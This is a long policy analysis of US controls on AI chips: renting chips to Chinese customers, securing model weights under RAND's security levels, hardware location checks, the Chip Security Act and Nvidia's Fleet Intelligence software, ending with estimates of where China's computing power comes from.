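Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data-centre operators and cloud companies. They must read a 132-page rule, screen customers again and rewrite contracts. Because the threshold is low, the rule also affects operators that do only a small part of their business with Chinese customers. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

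How much rental income operators lose depends on whether other customers want the chips. While computing power is scarce, an operator who drops a Chinese developer can probably rent the same servers to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price. Companies that built data centres in Malaysia mainly for the Chinese market would lose more.

Critics have long warned that controls on American cloud companies will push customers to foreign ones. The November rule reduces this risk because it also covers foreign companies that use American chips. A Singaporean operator with Nvidia servers needs a licence just as an American one does, and WilmerHale points out that the data-centre requirement makes no exception for American companies. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, since suppliers can't use the usual allowance for small amounts of American content. In the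 five countries, American companies have an advantage because they can receive chips without a licence.

A foreign operator could still avoid the controls by using chips that American rules don't cover. Huawei would be the obvious supplier, but as long as China is short of advanced chips, few are likely to be available for data centres in Malaysia. This objection will grow stronger if China produces more advanced chips.

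Sacks's argument about leverage has some force here, because Washington has more power over a company that rents chips than over one that owns smuggled chips or buys from Huawei. But leverage matters only if someone is prepared to use it, and before November no rule gave operators much reason to cut anyone off. Licensing could preserve some of that leverage if BIS approved limited rentals under conditions, which the rule allows because BIS will decide each case separately.

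The rule also puts pressure on other governments. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. Threatening Malaysia or Singapore could make them less willing to help with smuggling cases.

China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if Washington enforces the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A week later, according to Hindustan Times, the ministry instead extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China could still act, and its response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies. If he is right, strict enforcement is more likely than the rule itself to provoke retaliation.

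## The case for securing model weights

Export rules on chips, including the new limits on renting them, do not protect a model that an American company has already trained. Some people would therefore spend the next dollar on guarding the weights, because a thief who succeeds once gets the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and staff.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reported estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights take up terabytes and fit on a few portable drives. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At that price,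 the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

A developer whose weights are stolen also loses control over how people use the model. Normally, it can refuse a request for help with a cyberattack or close the customer's account. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are part of the weights or closely tied to them, so a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

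### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, which range from using stolen passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

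| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights stored only on servers, logs of every sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
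| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to prepare. It also warns that extra protection against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Strong protection on one server achieves little if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

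SL4's hardware limit on data transfer relies on the weight files being large. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under five hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, the copy would take about six months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, although a popular service would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously hamper legitimate work.

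The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, while others saw no need.

### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it, according to two people familiar with security assessments whom the Financial Times quoted in December 2026 (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)). If they are right, the two companies can resist ordinary criminals but remain vulnerable to states with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic replied that countering state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

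*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers publicly promise to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others promise nothing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) complained that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures even for models that could make chemical or biological terrorism much more likely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends hardened systems, encrypted processing, and access only for people who need it and only for as long as they need it. These measures are sensible, but recommending them is not evidence that a company follows them everywhere.

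RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the non-profit SL5 Task Force, aimed to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The group's draft standard, published in March 2026, targets 2028 or 2029. A company would prepare in advance so that it could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

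The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. To resist it, a company would keep the weights in enclaves within a network that has no outside connections. Only signed code that the company had tested could run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth would prevent a thief from sending the weights out even if other defences failed.

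Much of the preparation can't be rushed. Companies have to design security into a building before construction starts, and chipmakers need years to add security functions to a processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attack. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is using it, but thought it was not yet ready for everyday use in 2024.

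The copies of a model that serve customers are particularly exposed. Developers tend to train on purpose-built clusters that they control closely, but *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, points out that they serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. Isolating a training cluster therefore does not protect the copies that serve customers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current course, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5. The institute wants companies to adopt its standard, so it has a reason to stress the urgency. Still, its timetable and the SL3 ratings imply a period of at least a year or two when a determined state would have a good chance of breaking in.

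### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Financial Times' account a year later described weaknesses in the companies' defences, not a theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. These cases are weak evidence of whether Chinese intelligence can break into OpenAI.

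The lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model's weights. Skilled state hackers often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has already stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear of such a theft one time in five. Hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 17 per cent.

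Attackers have reached related systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email, and RAND lists earlier intrusions at Google and American intelligence agencies, which had invested heavily in security. Chinese companies' efforts to copy American models from their answers are some evidence that these companies don't have the weights, since they would have less need to copy the models if they did. However, an intelligence service could steal a model and keep it from China's commercial developers.

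### A stolen model still needs chips

*CloakLM* describes the marginal cost of running a stolen model as negligible. That is fair when comparing one answer with the cost of training, but not when running thousands of copies at once. Someone with C chips can run C / r copies, where r is the number of chips each copy needs.

Suppose a thief with 100,000 H100-equivalents steals a model that does $300 of work a day per copy, while the thief's own best model does $200. Each copy of either model needs 20 chips, so the thief can run 5,000 copies. The theft is then worth $100 a day per copy, or $500,000 a day in total. If chip controls had held the thief to 50,000 chips, it would be worth $250,000 a day.

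Chip controls can matter more after a theft. If this thief loses 50,000 chips, it can run 2,500 fewer copies, which would be worth $500,000 a day with the home-grown model and $750,000 a day with the stolen one. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Even if both countries had the same model, American companies could run about 16 times as many copies.

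The protection weakens as models need fewer chips to run. If the thief's engineers compress the model so that each copy needs only five chips, 5,000 copies will run on 25,000 chips. A thief who wanted no more than 5,000 copies would then lose nothing if the supply fell from 100,000 chips to 50,000.

Some uses of a stolen model need very few copies. Ten copies of the original model would run on 200 chips, few enough that no export control could reliably keep them from a government. A team that wanted help with hacking might need no more. Automated AI research would take many more chips, because Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer's models to do large amounts of research inside the company, and the experiments need chips too. A chip shortage would also slow a thief who wanted to train a successor much more than one who only adapted the stolen model to a new task. After a theft, chip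 controls would therefore still help against a rival who wants to overtake American developers, but they would do little against one who wants a dangerous model for a few operations.

### What a rival can get without stealing

China may have little to gain from stealing model weights if its own models are almost as good. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, and most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years" of American advantage. Judging by these scores, stealing a model already on sale would advance a Chinese developer by about half a year.

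An unreleased model could be worth more to a thief, who could not buy access to it. The tests compare models that outsiders can use, and a developer's internal models may be further ahead. Anthropic, for example, has kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and lets selected organisations use it for defence.

Powerful open-weight models may also become scarcer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Moonshot and Tencent have reduced the hacking abilities of recent models. If this continues, criminal groups and countries other than China will have more to gain from stealing American weights. China's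 incentive will change less because its developers keep their full models at home.

Distillation is a more serious objection, because it is already happening on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of requests, since at least late 2024. It says the companies used resellers and proxy services to hide who was making the requests, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money.

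Collecting ten billion tokens of answers would cost only $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, although the copier must still pay to train a model on them. The agencies say that distillation forms the core of these companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but the advisory's summary gives no figure for either saving. If distillation provides most of what a Chinese company wants, SL5 would prevent theft of the weights, but the company could still obtain similar abilities by querying the model.

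Distillation, however, reproduces the abilities that the copier thinks to ask about, and it needs a model that answers outsiders. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability at once, including those the developer trained the model to withhold, and can take a model before its release. A Chinese company that wants a better chatbot could reasonably settle for distillation, but an intelligence service that wants Mythos could not. Developers can also defend against both methods. RAND treats distillation as one of its 38 attack methods, and SL3 includes limits on how many queries each set of login details can make. Copiers can get round these limits more easily by using many accounts, so the developer also has to work out which accounts belong together.

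The methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems can leak too, and an employee could pass some of them on in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could then use them to train its own model without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for this knowledge. Weights are easier to protect because they are large files that most staff never need to copy.

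### A short lead and slower research

If Chinese developers catch up in about six and a half months, a stolen model will stay ahead of their own models for only about that long. This makes one theft less damaging to the American lead than the cost of the training run suggests. But if the hackers stay in the network, they can take the next model as well. Someone might also do lasting harm with a stolen model within a few weeks, for example by breaking into a power company.

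Strict security can also reduce the lead. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each weight enclave in a single building and moving large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution is to carry updates between buildings once a day. RAND also expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience more than lower levels do.

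Suppose SL5 measures slowed a developer's research by 10 per cent. Over a year it would lose 1.2 months of its lead, whereas a theft could wipe out the whole 6.5 months. Judged only by the effect on the lead, security that prevented such a theft would be worthwhile if the chance of one that year were otherwise above about 18 per cent. Counting the harm from misuse would justify the security at a lower risk of theft. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the slowdown. The draft standard's six-month switch is meant to delay most of it until a model is valuable enough to need the security, but the company may decide to switch too late.

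Adopting SL5 is a worse tradeoff for a single company than for the country. If OpenAI adopts it and slows down while Anthropic and Google do not, OpenAI loses ground to them long before it loses any to China.

### Who pays

rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* argues that the AI and computing industry, which pays for nearly all weight security at present, invests too little in it. To see why, suppose that better security costs a developer $500 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 10 to 2 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion, the improvement saves it $240 million a year on average, so it will not buy. If a theft would also do $10 billion of damage to the rest of the country, the public saves another $800 million. A subsidy of $260 million would make up the company's shortfall and bring the public about three times as much in avoided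 harm. The figures are invented, but a gap like this is the main argument for spending public money on a private company's network.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly gave the government another means of influence. It created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. The classification covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that no existing model qualified, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS would also have set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

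The classification did not cover closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open model, a gap that would have grown as open models were trained with more. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, every American closed model trained with fewer would have fallen outside the control, even if it was much more capable than the Chinese model.

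In May 2025, the month most exporters were due to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. Its November 2026 rule, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, made this formal. Holland & Knight confirm that the new rule removed the control on model weights (4E091) and a provision extending that control to weights trained abroad on American chips. Export licences don't stop hackers, so the control mattered mainly for companies that legally placed weights in foreign data centres, where BIS could have required guards, isolated networks and vetted staff.

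Some of the remaining options are cheap. The programme for a July workshop at the federal standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. NIST has also drafted a guideline on securing AI data centres. None of these is binding, but a common standard gives insurers, investors and government customers something specific to ask for. If Congress required SL3 or SL4 for the most capable models, paying for security would no longer put a company behind its American competitors, although the requirement would still slow them all down somewhat.

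Other help requires powers that companies don't have. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough for SL5, and suggest that classified contracts or a new law might be necessary. Companies may accept stricter security in exchange for public help with land, permits and electricity for new data centres. These centres take years to build and are much easier to secure at the design stage.

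BIS could also make secure storage of weights a condition of its chip export licences. It would first have to narrow the November rule's exemption for American companies, because they own most of the valuable weights.

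## The case for building controls into the chips

Export enforcement, remote-access rules and weight security all depend on people noticing that something is wrong. For example, an inspector visits a warehouse, a data-centre manager looks into a customer, or a security team spots a large file leaving the network. Hardware-enabled mechanisms move some of this work into the chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip). Officials still have to act on the results, but a computer can check a million chips every day, which no realistic number of inspectors could do.

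### Why inspectors are not enough

BIS's end-use checks have to cover goods of every kind, and each check shows only what was at one site on one day. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the conspirators set up dummy servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

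The dummies would have failed an electronic check. Each modern AI chip contains a secret key that it can use to sign a message, which proves that the message came from that chip. Engineers call this attestation. An empty case can't produce the signature, even if someone has put a sticker with a serial number on it.

Electronic checks are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers that check the chips $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Their figures come from a 2024 paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, so an independent estimate would be useful. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff to carry out the bill, at an average of $240,000 each a year.

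At the upper end, this comes to about $15 million a year. To add that much to buyers' costs, the checks would have to raise the price of each smuggled chip by about $19 to $103, if Epoch's range for the number of smuggled chips is right. The same calculation gave $220 to $1,230 for the extra enforcement budget. The comparison understates the cost of the chip checks, because it leaves out staff time at manufacturers and data centres, and the visits that follow a failed check.

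A reliable check could also let BIS approve more sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early rewrite of the bill, argues that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Suppose BIS approves 100,000 chips a year for a region and smugglers divert 10 per cent, or 10,000. If the checks cut diversion to 5 per cent, BIS could approve 200,000 chips without increasing the number smuggled, and American companies would sell twice as many. But if BIS doubled its approvals and the checks cut diversion only to 7.5 per cent, smugglers would get 15,000.

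### Location, usage and expiring licences

Location verification targets smuggling and does little about renting, since a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check even while a Chinese company used it from Shanghai. Usage reporting records a chip's activity, such as how heavily it is working and how it communicates with other chips. Officials could use these reports to spot a large training run by a customer who claimed to need far less computing power.

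An expiring licence makes a chip stop or slow down unless its owner regularly renews the licence. A smuggled chip of this kind would lose its value within months. Location and usage reports only alert officials, who then have to find the chip or punish someone.

| Function | On chips already sold | What new designs would add |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Possible on recent chips, if the owner installs an update | Better protection for the chip's secret key |
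| Usage reporting | Possible through software on the server, which the owner controls | Reports that the owner cannot alter |
| Expiring licence | Unreliable if the owner can restore older firmware | A secure processor that enforces the licence |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Nvidia's H100 appears to have some protection against restoring older firmware, but this protection is probably too weak. A control that relied on it could therefore need new chips.

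The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND and IAPS published early proposals for building controls into chips in 2024. At the time, nobody could find out where a chip was or who owned it after its export, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on officials to explore location features, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

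*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design: devices with stronger physical protection that could measure their own location and confirm only that they were in a permitted area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong enough devices of this type would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust them to follow the rules wherever they were.

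### How a delay reveals distance

The leading way to verify a chip's location relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took.

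Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a chip whose reply takes t milliseconds can be at most 100t km away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 8 ms, the chip is within 800 km of it. That rules out mainland China, because even the island of Hainan, in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km away. More landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must be inside all their circles.

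Real messages take longer because cables rarely run straight, every router adds a delay, other traffic can hold the message up, and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip is 300 km from the landmark and the cable route is 450 km long, light needs 4.5 ms for the round trip. If routers and signing add 3.5 ms, the reply arrives after 8 ms. That time shows only that the chip is within 800 km, which is correct but much looser than the actual distance.

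*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects such checks typically to identify only the country, although a very close landmark could be much more precise. Identifying the country is enough in Singapore. But Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 ms to rule China out, and ordinary delays could easily make the reply slower than that.

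A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in China or the network may just be busy. Repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply helps filter out congestion, which varies between checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes comparing the delays with past records for each landmark to find the chip's most likely location. This is more precise, but it gives up the certainty of the light-speed limit. If replies from 300 km away usually take 8 ms, officials may conclude that a chip replying in 8 ms is 300 km away, when it could be 700 km away on a straight private cable.

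The method works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it shows little during shipping and storage, and Transformer says that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. Most smuggled chips would therefore never respond, so the method would not show that they were in the wrong country. To notice the missing responses, BIS would need a register of exported chips and a date by which each one should first respond.

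Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, but they give no error rates. If BIS checked a million chips a day and wrongly failed one in a thousand, it would have 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeating the check would remove the false alarms caused by brief congestion, but chips in a data centre with an unusually indirect connection would keep failing. BIS could treat each site as one case, since chips in the same building share a connection. A million chips at sites of 5,000 each would mean at most 200 cases.

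Measuring how often a smuggled chip would pass is harder, because a useful trial would need skilled people trying to cheat. A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't include them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, says that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", Eastland reports. The bill's wording is looser. In June 2026 its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The version in the final defence package may differ.

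The June text covers controlled chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centres. It leaves out central processors, most network switches and anything inside the United States. It gives the Commerce Department a series of deadlines.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce must or may do | Date if the president signs in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
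| 270 days | Propose a rule | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism | December 2027 |
| Two years | Report on possible improvements, then again in each of the next three years | December 2028 |
| Up to two years after an assessment | May require the improvements | By December 2030 for the first assessment |

After a year, every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism", a way of verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted it to China or another destination of concern. Delay checks, periodic on-site audits, and periodic statements from American companies that they still securely control their chips all count. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

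FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Act, summarises it as requiring chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures. But a Commerce secretary who disliked these measures could rely on audits instead, which would leave inspectors to do the checking again. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who can predict a visit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports this objection.

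The March 2026 committee version that Rehman quotes required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress, so the department's report would limit what its rule could require. Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

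The June text would help with chips that never respond. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. The department's rule could also require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

Huizenga's text does not go as far as an expiring licence. It says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would restrict how a chip works outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The text does not forbid these functions, but Commerce could not claim that Congress had told it to demand them. The June version omits the 2025 draft's wording on verifying workloads and changing how smuggled chips work.

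Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and the Act's leading Democratic sponsor in the House, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill next year requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress voted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Their servers would run a small program that sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service, and the companies could use the results to show BIS which chips they have and where they are.

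Nvidia (2026) presented the software in May as a way to monitor and optimise large fleets of chips. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it also reports how heavily each chip is working. This is a basic form of usage reporting, but the software cannot turn a chip off.

The software runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Converge Digest says it supports attestation only on those newer chips. For an H100, officials would therefore have to rely more on the honesty of whoever runs the server, though the H100 prototype suggests Nvidia could improve this.

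Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone may have bought about that many. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar found no stated penalties for customers who refuse, and TecnoAndroid found no start date or explanation of how audits would verify location.

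Nvidia can put pressure on customers that want more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that it had already made enrolment a condition for South-East Asian cloud companies to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce hardware. But Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that disappears once the chips have gone on to China. Such a firm isn't a neocloud, and it will not install anything. A rule under the Act could do more because it would apply to the chip itself, whoever bought it.

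### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private technical discussions but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

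Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is limited evidence. Nvidia's decision to impose its own location software on foreign customers is stronger evidence. Together with the H100 prototype, it makes it hard to defend calling checks that identify a cooperative customer's country "infeasible". "Untested" is a fairer criticism if it means untested against smugglers who try to defeat the checks. The association's objection also applies only partly to a bill that accepts ordinary audits.

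Sources reasonably disagree about how soon delay-based tracking could be ready. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated it highly feasible but estimated it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that could be ready in about a year, which is also the Act's deadline. The firmware is probably the easy part, while setting up landmarks near every high-risk border and recording each chip's owner could take longer.

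### Security holes and distrust

Critics worry that hackers could exploit a chip function that responds to outsiders. The danger is small for a delay check, which exchanges a short message and uses an attestation feature that, according to Transformer, already has commercial uses. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would be a more attractive target, because a foreign military could use it to choose sites to attack.

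Expiring licences carry the greatest risk. A fault in the licensing system, or a hacker who took control of it, could stop chips that hospitals and friendly governments depend on. Leaving out a kill switch avoids this, but smuggled chips then keep working after officials find out about them. For any later improvements, the June text would require Commerce to study whether they created new vulnerabilities and to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks.

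Buyers may also suspect that the functions serve American intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia denies having. Washington wants to keep the most advanced chips out of China anyway, so losing Chinese buyers would matter less than losing those in Malaysia or the Gulf, who could turn to Huawei if it had chips to spare. Nvidia has tried to reassure customers by publishing the monitoring program's code for them to inspect. A chip that confirmed only that it was in a permitted area would reveal even less. Buyers might also accept the checks more readily if they led to faster licences.

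### Tampering

Avellar and Grunewald accept that determined smugglers could tamper with the timing of replies or take control of a landmark. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also reply in its place from another country. New chips could protect the key better, and more landmarks would make timing harder to fake. Officials could compare the results with a register and visit any site with odd replies.

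Even an imperfect check can make smuggling more expensive. A smuggler has to fool an inspector for only a day, but getting past a daily electronic check takes specialists and equipment for as long as the owner wants the chips to appear to be somewhere else. The extra cost per chip may still be low for a large shipment, because a smuggler can use one reliable method on thousands of chips.

### Chips that are already abroad

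TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring ways to support older Hopper and Ampere chips, but people who have smuggled H100s into China will not install the update. The June text would cover some older chips, because it applies to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as first exports. For example, old servers would need a mechanism before a lawful reseller in Singapore could send them to Indonesia.

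Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that needs no new chip functions. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a tenth of a customer's chips were missing, requesting one chip would reveal the loss one time in ten, and requesting 30 would reveal it about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace broken ones. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. The embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

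A requirement would protect new exports from the start, but smugglers could buy older chips second-hand until older chips became a small part of the total. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, new chips make up 1 − 1/gᵗ of it after t years. They pass half when t = ln 2 / ln g. The growth rates below are assumptions, and the dates are counted from the Act's deadlines for a first rule and for the earliest improvements.

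| Yearly growth in the stock | Time until new chips are half of it | If the requirement starts in December 2027 | If it starts in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | December 2028 | December 2031 |
| 50% | 1.7 years | About September 2029 | About September 2032 |
| 25% | 3.1 years | About January 2031 | About January 2034 |

Retiring old chips would bring these dates forward. If owners scrapped a tenth of their older chips each year, the 50 per cent case would arrive about four months sooner. Location checks could also cover much of the stock sooner, because Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already support attestation and their owners only need to run the software. Expiring licences that depend on new chip designs would probably not cover most computing power until the 2030s.

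The stock of chips in China would change more slowly than these figures suggest. If the controls worked, fewer new chips would arrive, and Chinese companies would keep using their unmonitored ones for longer.

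## Where China gets its computing power, and what moves when a route closes

Location checks could catch some smuggled chips, and licences for remote access affect only the chips that Chinese companies rent. What either control could achieve depends on how much computing power China gets through the route it covers, and how much of that would shift to other routes if that one closed. No government publishes either number. Independent researchers have estimated the first, with wide margins of error, but they can only infer the second from what happened after earlier rules took effect.

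### Four sources of computing power

The fullest count is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad up to about the end of 2025. The total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 per cent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

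| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Lawful purchase from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

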